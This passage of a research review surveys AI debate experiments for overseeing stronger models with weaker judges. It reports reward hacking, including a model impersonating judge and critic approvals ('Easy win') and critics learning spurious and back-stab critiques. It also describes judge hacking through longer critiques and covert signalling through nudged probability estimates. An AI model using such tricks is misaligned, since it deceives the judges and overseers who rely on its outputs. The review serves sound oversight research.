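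This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a more practical result for computations that a debater can carry out in full. One debater writes out every step, the other points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater does only a little more work than the computation requires, and the number of human judgments stays constant however long the computation is. Their protocol without cross-examination also needed a constant number of human judgments, but the judge's other work grew with the memory the computation used.

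Language models are easy to copy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest either running several copies or querying the same model with earlier messages removed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the procedure as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking whether a proposition is true. Prover-estimator debate makes a similar context-free query in its last round. The 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues also uses the term "cross-examination" for one debater checking the other's written computation, which doesn't need a saved copy.

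### Tests with people

Researchers can't save a copy of a person, so the human experiments used backtracking as one substitute. If Bob's answer surprised Alice, they returned to the original statement, Bob settled what he had meant, and they replayed the debate from there. This relied on good faith, because a debater who was losing could keep asking to go back.

Another substitute used teams. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a version in which a teammate of Bob's sees the debate only up to the disputed statement and then answers Alice's question. This gives Bob a reason to leave clear notes about what he means. In an earlier version, which the researchers had not tested, Alice's teammate had to guess which of two answers came from Bob's teammate, and a correct guess won the debate. A reader of the proposal pointed out that a random guess is right half the time, so any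 team with less than an even chance of winning would do better to challenge an answer and guess.

Barnes and colleagues aimed for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. They reported only that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, which is weak evidence for the method, especially as people were standing in for copies of a debater.

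No published experiment seems to have tested saved copies of debaters in debates between language models. The closest is *LM vs LM* (2023), in which one model, the examiner, questions another to find factual errors. The questioning substantially improved error detection, although mistakes in the examiner's reasoning sometimes led to wrong decisions. The experiment showed that questions can expose false claims, but it had no opposing debater and no judge to persuade, so it did not test whether questions can stop a trained debater from changing what it means.

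### What cross-examination leaves open

A skilled debater might learn to give answers too vague to use against it but not vague enough to look evasive. An honest debater can also give inconsistent answers. Two copies of it may disagree about an obscure question, and the rules let the opponent ask about ten times and show the judge only the most damaging answer.

Barnes and colleagues also worried that training might never converge. A dishonest debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies, even though all of them are the same model. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies and teammates lose if they choose different moves. If a team reliably plays rock, its opponents can predict this and play paper, but if its members choose at random, they will often fail to match. Teammates can't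 secretly agree on a move, so no strategy is stable, and the researchers thought that debate with cross-examination might have no equilibrium for the same reason.

Cross-examination also does nothing about obfuscated arguments. Bob can answer every question consistently and still win if neither debater can find the flaw.

Giving each debater access to the other's thinking also doesn't control which true things they choose to say. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, examine a protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) in which one debater estimates a probability at every step of a computation. The opponent can challenge an estimate, but the judge ignores small errors, up to about one part in 600 in the simplest case, because human judgments vary too much to check the figure exactly. A debater could therefore nudge its estimates slightly up to signal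 one thing and slightly down to signal another, while still winning with the right answer. Each nudge conveys very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for errors that persist over several rounds, which limits this kind of signalling but gives the judge more work.

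## A proposer and a critic: when a critic helps the judge

Most debate experiments assign the two debaters opposite answers, one right and one wrong. This makes the results easy to score, but it doesn't fit many of the tasks people give AI systems. Someone who asks for a program, for example, gets a single program and needs to know whether it works. In the natural form of debate for such a task, one model, the proposer, writes a solution and another, the critic, assesses it.

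### Who chooses what to argue

Assigning answers also forces one debater to argue for something it probably thinks is false. Elasky and Nakasako of Palaestra Research objected in February 2026 that developers shouldn't want to train models to do this. Assigned answers may distort experiments too. Kenton and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that developers had trained their debater models to be honest. This may handicap the debater with the wrong answer, so the judge might do well only because that debater is bad at lying.

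Consultancy has a similar problem when experimenters choose the consultant's answer, because a real assistant would normally give the answer it thought was right. Open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own answer, is a fairer baseline.

Debate formats differ in how much freedom they give each side:

| Format | Who chooses the first answer | What the other side does |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned-side debate | The experimenters | Defends the other answer |
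| Open debate | The first debater | Has to oppose it |
| Proposer-critic debate | The proposer | Agrees or disagrees |

Suppose two copies of a model, Alice and Bob, both believe that Alaska is the best destination. In assigned-side debate, one of them has to argue for Bali anyway. In open debate, Alice can choose Alaska, but Bob still has to argue against it. In proposer-critic debate, Bob can say that he found nothing wrong with her choice. The rules no longer require either of them to lie, though both still can if they expect the judge to believe the lie.

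Kenton and colleagues introduced open debate in their 2024 experiments, reusing their assigned-side debates. They asked the debater model each question directly, then treated the debater assigned to that answer as the one who had chosen it. In open consultancy, judges believed the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so training on their verdicts could have reinforced its mistakes. In open debate, judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers and a little worse at accepting right ones. On reading tasks where only the debaters could see the text, open consultancy was more accurate overall, probably because the consultant usually chose correctly and an opponent arguing against a correct answer could only mislead the judge.

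Some of this drawback is unavoidable in open debate, because Bob has to invent a case against Alice even when she is right. Kenton and colleagues suggested letting both debaters choose their answers freely, even if they choose the same one.

### Testing a critic who may agree

In Elasky and Nakasako's first experiments with free choice, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons. They used GPT-5-mini as the debater and the smaller GPT-5-nano as the judge, and also tested a similar pair of Alibaba's Qwen models. In the worst case, two GPT-5-mini proposers each wrote a program and defended it. The judge accepted 90% of the wrong programs after a debate, compared with 39% after two separate consultancies and 30% when it saw only the programs.

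Faulty tests explain much of the 90% figure. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and last day. January 1 to January 10 gives ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, the judge accepted them, and this counted as a mistake. Faulty tests can't explain every loss, though, since at least three of the 11 were on logic puzzles that didn't use these tests.

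*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore used tasks with more reliable answers. These were 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+, where a program has to pass hidden tests, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where a model works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution, so the critic's role was to help it check the solution rather than supply missing facts.

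Each debate had four steps:

1. The proposer writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the solution and declares whether it agrees, with reasons.
3. The two exchange speeches for two rounds. They write simultaneously in each round and can't change sides.
4. The judge reads everything and decides whether the solution is correct.

The main baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer wrote a solution and defended it without a critic. The researchers also tested shorter versions of both formats that left out the speeches in step 3. The judge saw only the solution in the short consultancy, and the solution plus the critic's opening assessment in the short debate.

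They scored judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy can flatter a judge who accepts nearly everything. For wrong solutions, the F1 score is

F1 = 2c / (2c + a + b),

where c is the number of wrong solutions that the judge rejects, a is the number of right solutions it rejects, and b is the number of wrong solutions it accepts. The score for right solutions works the same way with the roles reversed, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who accepts all 100 has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 0.41, because its score for wrong solutions is zero. A judge who accepts 60 of the right solutions and rejects 20 of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 80% and a macro-F1 of 0.76.

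The researchers tested five pairings of a stronger debater model, which played both proposer and critic, with a weaker judge. The last column gives the difference in macro-F1 between debate and consultancy, in hundredths:

| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
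| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

Debate clearly helped Gemini, Claude and the larger Qwen pairing. It made no detectable difference for the smaller Qwen pairing or for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, although the experiment could have missed a gain of 3 to 5 points there.

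The larger Qwen result depended partly on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own checks. With a simpler prompt, the judge did better in consultancy and about the same in debate, so debate's gain over consultancy fell to 7.3 points.

Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. The share of all verdicts in which the judge accepted a wrong solution fell from 16.0% with consultancy to 8.7% with debate for the larger Qwen pairing, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini, and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Claude. Judges didn't reject more correct solutions. This matters for training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the proposer to produce more like it.

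Claude's judge, by contrast, was too strict when it saw only the solution, and wrongly rejected a correct answer in 21.0% of cases. The critic's opening assessment reduced wrong rejections to 0.8%, while wrong acceptances rose from 16.0% to 19.2%. A critic that is free to agree can therefore also help by confirming correct answers that the judge would otherwise reject.

One reader objected that macro-F1 can favour a judge that merely splits its verdicts more evenly between accepting and rejecting. In the discussion of a follow-up post, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), the researchers replied that plain accuracy had also risen, by 7.6 to 10.9 points on the three pairings that gained.

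### What the critic and the judge each have to do

Elasky and colleagues explain the results by saying that a critic helps the judge only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says.

For the first condition, they compared the critic with a judge that saw only the solution. The critic was clearly better in the three pairings that gained. It was only 0.7 points better in the smaller Qwen pairing and slightly worse in the gpt-oss pairing, so it could give those judges little useful information.

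Whether a critic helps depends on whether it checks solutions better than the judge does. People often expect critics to help because checking a solution is easier than writing one. Checking was easier for all five debater models, which solved 60–74% of the problems themselves but scored 76–91% when they checked solutions, yet two of the five didn't help their judges.

To test the second condition, the researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether judges who reached the right verdict had done any checking of their own. In the three pairings that gained, the judge had done so in 91–100% of the full debates it judged correctly. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smaller Qwen judge checked in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. When a critic was present, these judges tended to summarise the argument rather than test it.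 No person checked Claude's labels, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large for small labelling errors to explain.

Elasky and colleagues report a programming problem in which a critic helped the judge find an error. The program had to build a tree, a branching structure of connected points, whose branch sizes added up to a requested total. For three points the smallest possible total is 5, but the program accepted a request for 3. A judge who saw only the solution reran the examples from the problem statement and passed it. In the debate, the critic argued that the program's lower limit was wrong, and the judge then worked through the three-point case itself and rejected the program.

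The gpt-oss judge did the opposite on another problem. The critic correctly warned that the program would fail when the input was zero, where it printed 4 instead of 1. The judge wrote a table of test cases in which the program had a special rule for zero and printed 1, but the program had no such rule. The judge accepted the program with a confidence of 0.99.

Critics make mistakes too, most often by approving a wrong solution, which they did in 7–20% of cases. They rarely raised false objections on the logic puzzles (0.8–1.7% of cases) but did so more often on code (3.0–10.7%). In one debate, the critic traced a correct program by hand but left out a step that reduced a counter, and got the wrong output. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the same trace. A judge who can't run the program may find such an error convincing.

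### How much the judge adds

The follow-up post raises doubts about how much the successful judges checked. The larger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Question difficulty must explain part of this drop, since critics make more mistakes on hard questions. Even so, Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judges were probably "rubber stamping" the critics' views. In the three pairings that improved, the judges' final scores were within 3 points of the critics' own scores.

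The two findings can both be true, because a judge can work through an example and still reach the critic's conclusion. But if the judge mostly adopts the critic's verdict, developers could use that verdict as the reward and leave the judge out. This would be reasonable with the critics in these experiments, which followed instructions to assess solutions accurately. Once training rewards a critic for convincing the judge, the judge has to notice when the critic is wrong, and these judges did worst in those cases.

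A researcher who had worked on assigned-side debate made a related objection. He said that a critic who is allowed to agree with the proposer looks like a "scaffolded grader" (a grading model with some extra steps), and that the case that matters for oversight is when the debaters really oppose each other. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their format wasn't adversarial and said they wanted to train models on both adversarial and non-adversarial formats.

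Under the reward they propose for training, the debaters would still compete whenever they disagreed. If they agreed, neither would gain anything, and both would lose if the judge found the solution wrong. Bob could earn a reward only by disagreeing and convincing the judge, so he would still have a reason to look for flaws, and also to invent them if the judge was easy to fool. The May experiments involved no training, so they can't show whether he would learn to find real flaws or invent them.

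### Stronger judges, second consultants and rebuttals

If the critic helps by knowing better than the judge, a stronger judge should benefit less from it. The researchers tested this in the larger Qwen pairing by using the debater model as the judge too. Debate's gain over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The debate score hardly changed, from 0.833 to 0.837, while the consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.805. With the simpler prompt, the remaining gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

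The critic's benefit doesn't seem to come just from giving the judge more to read. In a preliminary test on the two Qwen pairings, adding a second consultant that wrote and defended its own solution made no clear difference to the larger pairing's score and lowered the smaller pairing's by 5.6 points.

The speeches after the critic's opening assessment added nothing either. In the three pairings that gained, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them 94–99% of the time. Leaving them out cut the cost of a debate between Claude models from about $1.55 to $0.76 per puzzle, excluding the cost of producing the solution. Kenton and colleagues likewise found in 2024 that cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

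Despite both results, rebuttals may still be useful in training, where critics can learn tricks such as the invented quotations in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiments. Critics that are only prompted have not been trained to use such tricks, so a proposer has less to correct.

### How far five pairings go

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Both conditions held in the three pairings that gained and neither held in the two that didn't, so the experiment can't show whether one condition alone would be enough. The pairings that gained also used the more capable models, which may explain the results equally well. The critic and judge always came from the same family of models, so they may share blind spots.

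The follow-up post added three sets of mathematics problems, on which the larger Qwen pairing and gpt-oss both did better with debate than with consultancy. This shows that gpt-oss can gain over consultancy on one kind of task and not another. Only the larger Qwen judge also did better with debate than when it saw the solution alone, scoring 0.690 rather than 0.641. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.750 with the solution alone. Consultancy lowered its score to 0.682, because the one-sided defence persuaded it to accept wrong answers. For gpt-oss, the critic only undid the harm caused by the proposer's speeches, and the developers would have done as well to show the judge no speeches.

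Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers test the critic and judge on a small set of labelled examples before relying on debate. The test takes little work and would have identified the two pairings that didn't gain. But it requires known answers, and debate is meant mainly for tasks where nobody knows the answer. Developers would have to assume that a critic that outperforms the judge on tasks they can check also does so on tasks they can't.

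### People and AI models as judges

All the judges in these experiments were AI models. An October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people more reliably than it helped AI judges. The study used assigned-side debate, with two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defending opposite statements about science and technology. In one debate, one copy argued that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other argued that it had only supported exploratory research into them. Judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterward.

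The rise in human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% is based on only 92 of the study's 507 participants, because the others took part in different experiments. Nineteen of the 92 switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. Accuracy stayed roughly the same among another 80 people who questioned a single consultant, with 16 switching to the right answer and 18 switching away from it.

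People who heard only one side (consultancy) still became more confident. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 among people who read a debate. A developer who relied on confident verdicts from consultancy would therefore be misled.

The evidence that debate beats consultancy for human judges is weaker than these figures suggest. The two groups' final accuracies differed by about 9 points, but with so few people, the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points. The groups also started at different accuracy levels. In addition, the consultant had an assigned statement, so debate was compared with the easier baseline that open consultancy is meant to replace.

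AI judges did not generally improve. Of eight models that judged without instructions about what to believe, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, and the other two small models also declined, though not significantly. Debate was no better than consultancy with Claude Sonnet 4, the only AI judge tested on both formats.

One likely reason is that the AI judges already knew many of the answers. The five commercial models were right 85–93% of the time before they read anything, which left little room to improve. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read, and debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both people (from 60% to 88%) and AI judges (from 48% to 76%). AI judges seem able to learn from a debate that gives them new information,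 but they may be worse at using one to correct what they already believe.

To test this, Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to start from a mistaken general belief. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The judges were role-playing, with instructions both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons. The results may therefore reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions more than how it changes its mind.

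Experiments that use only AI judges can overstate or understate how much debate helps. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate gave AI judges little or no advantage over answering alone when nothing was hidden from them. People who know less about the subject might have gained more. Kenton and colleagues also suspected that their judges were at a disadvantage because developers mostly train models to answer questions rather than judge arguments. They proposed training models to judge.

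The gains that Elasky and colleagues measured may not carry over to people either. Their judges could work through a program step by step for each of 976 problems, which few people would have the skill or patience to do. Earlier studies they cite found that AI-written critiques help people notice flaws in summaries and code, but neither 2026 study had people judge a proposer and a critic who was free to agree.

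Even if people turn out to be good judges, they can't judge every debate used in training. Developers will want AI models to judge most of them, so the weaknesses of AI judges will shape what the debaters learn. A critic that helps people find the truth could still learn to mislead the AI judge that decides its reward.

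## Training a proposer and a critic against each other

Unlike a critic that is only prompted to assess a solution, a trained critic gets a reward for convincing the judge, as does the proposer. Both will learn whatever convinces that judge, including tricks that work only because the judge makes mistakes.

### How training exploits a weak judge

Developers already train models on the verdicts of AI judges, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The model writes many answers, the judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more common. Reward hacking happens when the model raises its score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better. A model can do this without planning to deceive the judge. For example, if the judge accepts wrong solutions slightly more often when they sound confident, training will make the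 model sound more confident.

Suppose 70 of a model's 100 solutions are right. Early in training, the judge accepts 63 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones, so the average reward is 0.72. Later it accepts 69 of the right ones and 27 of the wrong ones. The average reward is now 0.96, but the solutions are no better. Kenton and colleagues detect this in their 2026 experiments with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well verdicts track the truth:

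MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of right solutions that the judge accepts, and FN is the number of right solutions it rejects. TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge who guesses scores about 0. In the example, the MCC falls from 0.61 to 0.20.

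On most tasks worth overseeing, nobody has the true answers needed to calculate this. Developers would see only the reward, which keeps rising.

One of the models that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic had to solve a counting puzzle. A boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a pile one at a time, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. The model assumed that letter 9 always arrived after lunch and was typed first. The orders then differed only in which of the first seven letters remained, giving 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the other letters are done. If k of the first seven remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the correct total is 704. After its calculation, the model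 added "Easy win" and imaginary approving reviews by the judge and by a critic that wasn't taking part, and the judge accepted the solution.

By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the model's solutions impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way, almost all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

### One model in two roles

Kenton and colleagues compared training without a critic to two forms of debate. They also trained a model on the true answers, to estimate the best result a judge could produce.

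| Protocol | What happens before the reward | Who sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | Alice writes a solution | The judge |
| AB | Alice writes a solution, then Bob criticises it | The judge |
| ABA | As in AB, then Alice replies | The judge |
| True answers | Alice writes a solution | A program that checks her final answer |

Alice and Bob were the same model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with different prompts. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen during training. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems by itself. The debater model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model was judging a stronger one for most of the training.

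For each problem, the training system picks one turn at random. It keeps the earlier turns fixed, has the model write several versions of the chosen turn, and plays out the rest of the debate for each version. The judge gives eight verdicts on each debate. Alice's reward is the share r of verdicts in her favor, and Bob's is 1 − r.

Suppose the system picks Bob's turn, and he writes three critiques of the same solution. The judge sides with Alice in seven of eight verdicts after the first critique, six after the second and one after the third. Bob's rewards are

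1 − 7/8 = 0.125, 1 − 6/8 = 0.25 and 1 − 1/8 = 0.875.

Training makes critiques like the third more likely. The calculation is the same whether the error described in that critique is real or made up, so the critic's accuracy after training depends on how well the judge can tell the difference.

### What the critic changed

Without Bob, accuracy on new problems peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. With him, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peaks themselves were 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap:

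(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

The gain of two percentage points is small and based on three training runs without a critic, four with a critic and one on true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but they warn that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The stability is more useful than the higher peak. Comparing peaks favors training without a critic, because only someone with the true answers would know to stop at the peak.

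Debate took longer to reach its peak. The researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep the two-player training stable, and only half of the training went into writing solutions. Because Alice and Bob share one network, learning one role may also interfere with the other.

Kenton and colleagues also found no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, in which debaters forget how to expose lies and then start lying again. To check for it, they matched each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice improved for roughly the first 40% of training and Bob for the first 25%, after which the results changed little.

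Some of Bob's critiques were good. In one problem, Alice had to minimise an expression. She worked out that a certain quantity could never be less than about 3.62, and then calculated her answer as if it could equal 3.62. Bob pointed out in under 100 words that no allowed values reach that bound. The judge checked, agreed and rejected her answer. In another problem, Alice's solution was right, but Bob accused her of contradicting herself over a special case. The judge went through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

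By the end of training, Bob's instructions made little difference. One version of his prompt called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but later he rarely conceded and behaved just like a Bob told to make the strongest case against Alice.

The reward also overrode Alice's instructions to mislead. Kenton and colleagues told her to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. At first she obeyed, though she sometimes revealed the instruction ("Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer"), and her accuracy started far below normal. Training then raised it to about the usual peak, with or without Bob, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win than hiding an error. When the researchers also told Bob to mislead a weakened judge, he kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge kept believing him,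 yet Alice's accuracy still improved. This is a mild test, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be much harder to change than one following a prompt.

### The word limit as a handicap

In the first attempts at AB, Bob could write as much as he liked. His critiques became much longer, and he soon won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. This also ruins Alice's training, because if she loses whatever she writes, her better solutions earn the same reward as her worse ones.

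Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting critiques and replies to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Alice's solutions had no limit. Each word over the limit in a critique reduced Bob's reward by a fixed amount. If the limit is 100 words and the reduction is 0.001 per word, a 400-word critique loses Bob 0.3, so padding raises his reward only if it wins him more than 30% of the judge's votes.

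The word limit handicaps Bob by preventing the long arguments that were winning him the debates. A handicap like komi in Go, which adjusts the score but doesn't restrict either player's moves, would do little here, because a Bob who wins every vote would still do so after any modest adjustment.

The 100-word limit may also be too short for an honest critic to explain some errors to a weaker judge. Bob could explain the unreachable bound in a few sentences, but other errors depend on how several steps of a long argument fit together, and debate is meant for such arguments. Raising the limit to 150 words brought back some of the earlier problems. Bob became more aggressive, used bold type and occasionally dominated, although Alice's accuracy held up. Kenton and colleagues did not report results for longer limits, and they expect debate training to end in judge hacking by default unless developers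 restrict the players somehow.

### Critics that learned to reject everything

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) got a less reassuring result in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. Theirs are the propose-critique-decide experiments in which critics learned to save their attack for the final turn. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-30B on the harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. In the shorter protocol, the critic spoke once after the proposer; the longer one added a reply from the proposer and then a second turn for the critic.

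The proposer's accuracy rose in both protocols, ending between the levels reached by consultancy and by training on true answers, as the researchers had hoped. But in the longer protocol, the judge began to reject more and more correct solutions after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. It often began by agreeing that the solution appeared correct, then declared it "INCORRECT" in its last turn. Wells and colleagues call these the spurious-critique and back-stab strategies. They saw the same pattern develop more slowly when Qwen3-30B itself was the judge.

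The proposer could improve while the judge got worse, because it can learn as long as the judge accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the critic is so persuasive that the judge accepts only 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. A right solution still earns the proposer three times as much reward on average. The training method compares eight debates on the same problem and rewards the proposer for doing better than its own average, so the proposer can learn from this difference. The difference disappears if the judge becomes equally likely to accept right and wrong solutions, as happens when the critic wins every time.

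Wells and colleagues think this may be acceptable if developers only want good solutions and will never use the critic. But it would be a poor basis for oversight if anyone later relied on the critic's opinion or the judge's verdict. It also makes the proposer's training depend on a margin that the critic is rewarded for removing.

They blame the rules of the game, under which the critic is rewarded only when the judge rejects the solution, faces no penalty for dishonesty, and speaks last. They suggest penalizing the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They don't yet know whether these changes would produce a robust protocol or whether the critic would learn another way to exploit the rules.

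Kenton and colleagues offer a different explanation. The debaters and the judge in the study by Wells and colleagues could already solve most of the MATH problems, so there was little left to learn, and Kenton and colleagues think this led the team to limit the debaters' reasoning to 768 tokens (a few hundred words). The problems Kenton and colleagues used left more room for improvement. The two studies also used different judges and different limits on what the critic could write, and Wells and colleagues used only one dataset and ran each protocol once, so comparing the studies can't settle which difference mattered. But Kenton and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they removed the word limit or weakened the judge, which suggests that their critic was not inherently more honest but had fewer opportunities to be dishonest.

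### Whether the critic needs training

If training the critic does more harm than good, developers might train only the proposer. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) tests this idea without training any models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. That came to about 52,500 texts and cost around $500 per question. A weaker judge then scored the debates.

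The researchers then imitated training by selection. Best-of-n means drawing n solutions at random from the pool and keeping the one with the highest score. If a pool holds N solutions ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), the chance of keeping the one with rank i is

(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the chance of keeping the judge's favourite rises from 2% when n = 1 to about 18% when n = 10. Increasing n selects more strongly for what the judge likes, much as longer training would. Critiques can be selected the same way, by keeping the one that lowers the solution's score the most.

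On programming problems, selecting solutions for the judge's approval alone made them win more often and be right less often. Adding an ordinary critic fixed this. Selecting the most damaging critiques on top of that made no significant difference, on programming or on the other two kinds of task. A made-up example with two solutions shows how this can happen:

| Solution | Score without a critic | Average score after a critique | Score after the most damaging critique |
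|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Wrong | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Without a critic, the wrong solution scores higher and is selected. An average critique is enough to put the right solution ahead, and the most damaging critique widens the gap without changing which solution is selected. In a follow-up, one of the researchers found that averaging the judge's scores over many critiques helped a great deal, while picking the harshest critique usually added little.

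A critique can be damaging without being correct. One problem involved a random walk on a star-shaped tree, and the proposed program used a wrong formula. In the simplest case, with two arms of one step each, the formula gives an average of 6 steps to visit both tips. Arcadia Alignment presents a critique of this program as a successful counterexample, and after reading it the judge gave the program no chance of being right. The critique gave 4 as the true answer. The answer is actually 5, because the walk takes one step to the first tip, one step back, and three more on average to reach the other tip. The critic correctly rejected the formula but for a wrong reason, and the judge missed the mistake.

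Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that the critic, Bob, has to learn alongside Alice. In preliminary runs, they trained Alice against a critic that never changed, and she did no better than with no critic at all.

Both results may be right, because best-of-n treats each question separately and can only choose among solutions that an untrained model already writes. In training, a trick that works on one problem carries over to the next, so Alice has thousands of chances to discover what a fixed critic overlooks. Such tricks seem to carry over easily, since a judge has similar weaknesses on every problem even though each problem needs different mathematics. Kenton and colleagues found that on problems a model hadn't trained on, its reward from a judge held up well, whereas its reward from true answers dropped much more. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that training the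 critic might start to matter once the proposer has learned to exploit a fixed one, but the question is still open.

Kenton and colleagues also froze Alice and trained only the critic, Bob, with two different rewards based on the true answers. The first was for correctly saying whether Alice's solution was right, and Bob learned to do this fairly well. The second was given only if the judge reached the correct verdict after hearing Bob, and he improved slowly with it. So Bob could learn to recognise errors that he couldn't get the judge to accept. Either the judge rarely changed its initial judgement or its verdicts were too noisy for Bob to learn from.

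That is a serious limit on debate, because an honest critic is useful only if the truth can persuade the judge. The rules of this game may make the judge harder to persuade. The judge had to decide only whether Alice's final answer was correct, and an answer might be right by luck even when Bob found a flaw in the reasoning. The judge therefore had to work out the answer for itself, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

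### Why a reply may help in training

Elasky and colleagues found that speeches after the critic's opening assessment added nothing, but they tested models that had not been trained to debate. When Kenton and colleagues trained models with a weakened judge, however, accuracy and the judge's MCC held up best with ABA, less well with AB and worst with A. Training with the weakened judge and ABA produced solutions almost as accurate as training with the standard judge and AB.

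Bob went on bluffing in ABA much as he did in AB, rather than learning to raise real errors, but the weak judge no longer fell for it as easily. In one debate, he told the judge to look very carefully at a derivative in Alice's solution that was in fact correct, without saying what was wrong with it. Alice replied that the calculation was standard and correct, and the judge accepted her answer. The reply therefore seems to help by making Alice's reward depend on her solution again rather than on Bob's rhetoric.

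A reply can also help a proposer defend a wrong answer. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, adding replies raised accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs in Lean, where the proposer won more often but was right less often. Giving the proposer more time to think worked better for those proofs than any form of debate.

### Learning from verdicts alone

All these experiments assume that setting debaters against each other is a good way to learn from a judge. Lechner and colleagues examine this assumption in a mathematical model, in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, face a long series of questions. They know what kinds of judge are possible but not which one they have, and after each debate they learn only the verdict, not the true answer.

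Training a critic against a proposer can fail if the critic has the wrong goal. Suppose the same yes-or-no question comes up in every round, and Alice, the proposer, can support her answer with either of two arguments. One is decisive, so the judge gives the true answer whatever Bob, the critic, says. The other is indecisive, and the judge agrees with Bob. If Alice chooses at random, there is a one in four chance that she starts with the wrong answer and the indecisive argument. If Bob then contradicts her, she loses and tries something else. If he agrees with her, she wins, has no reason to change, and gives the wrong answer in every later round.

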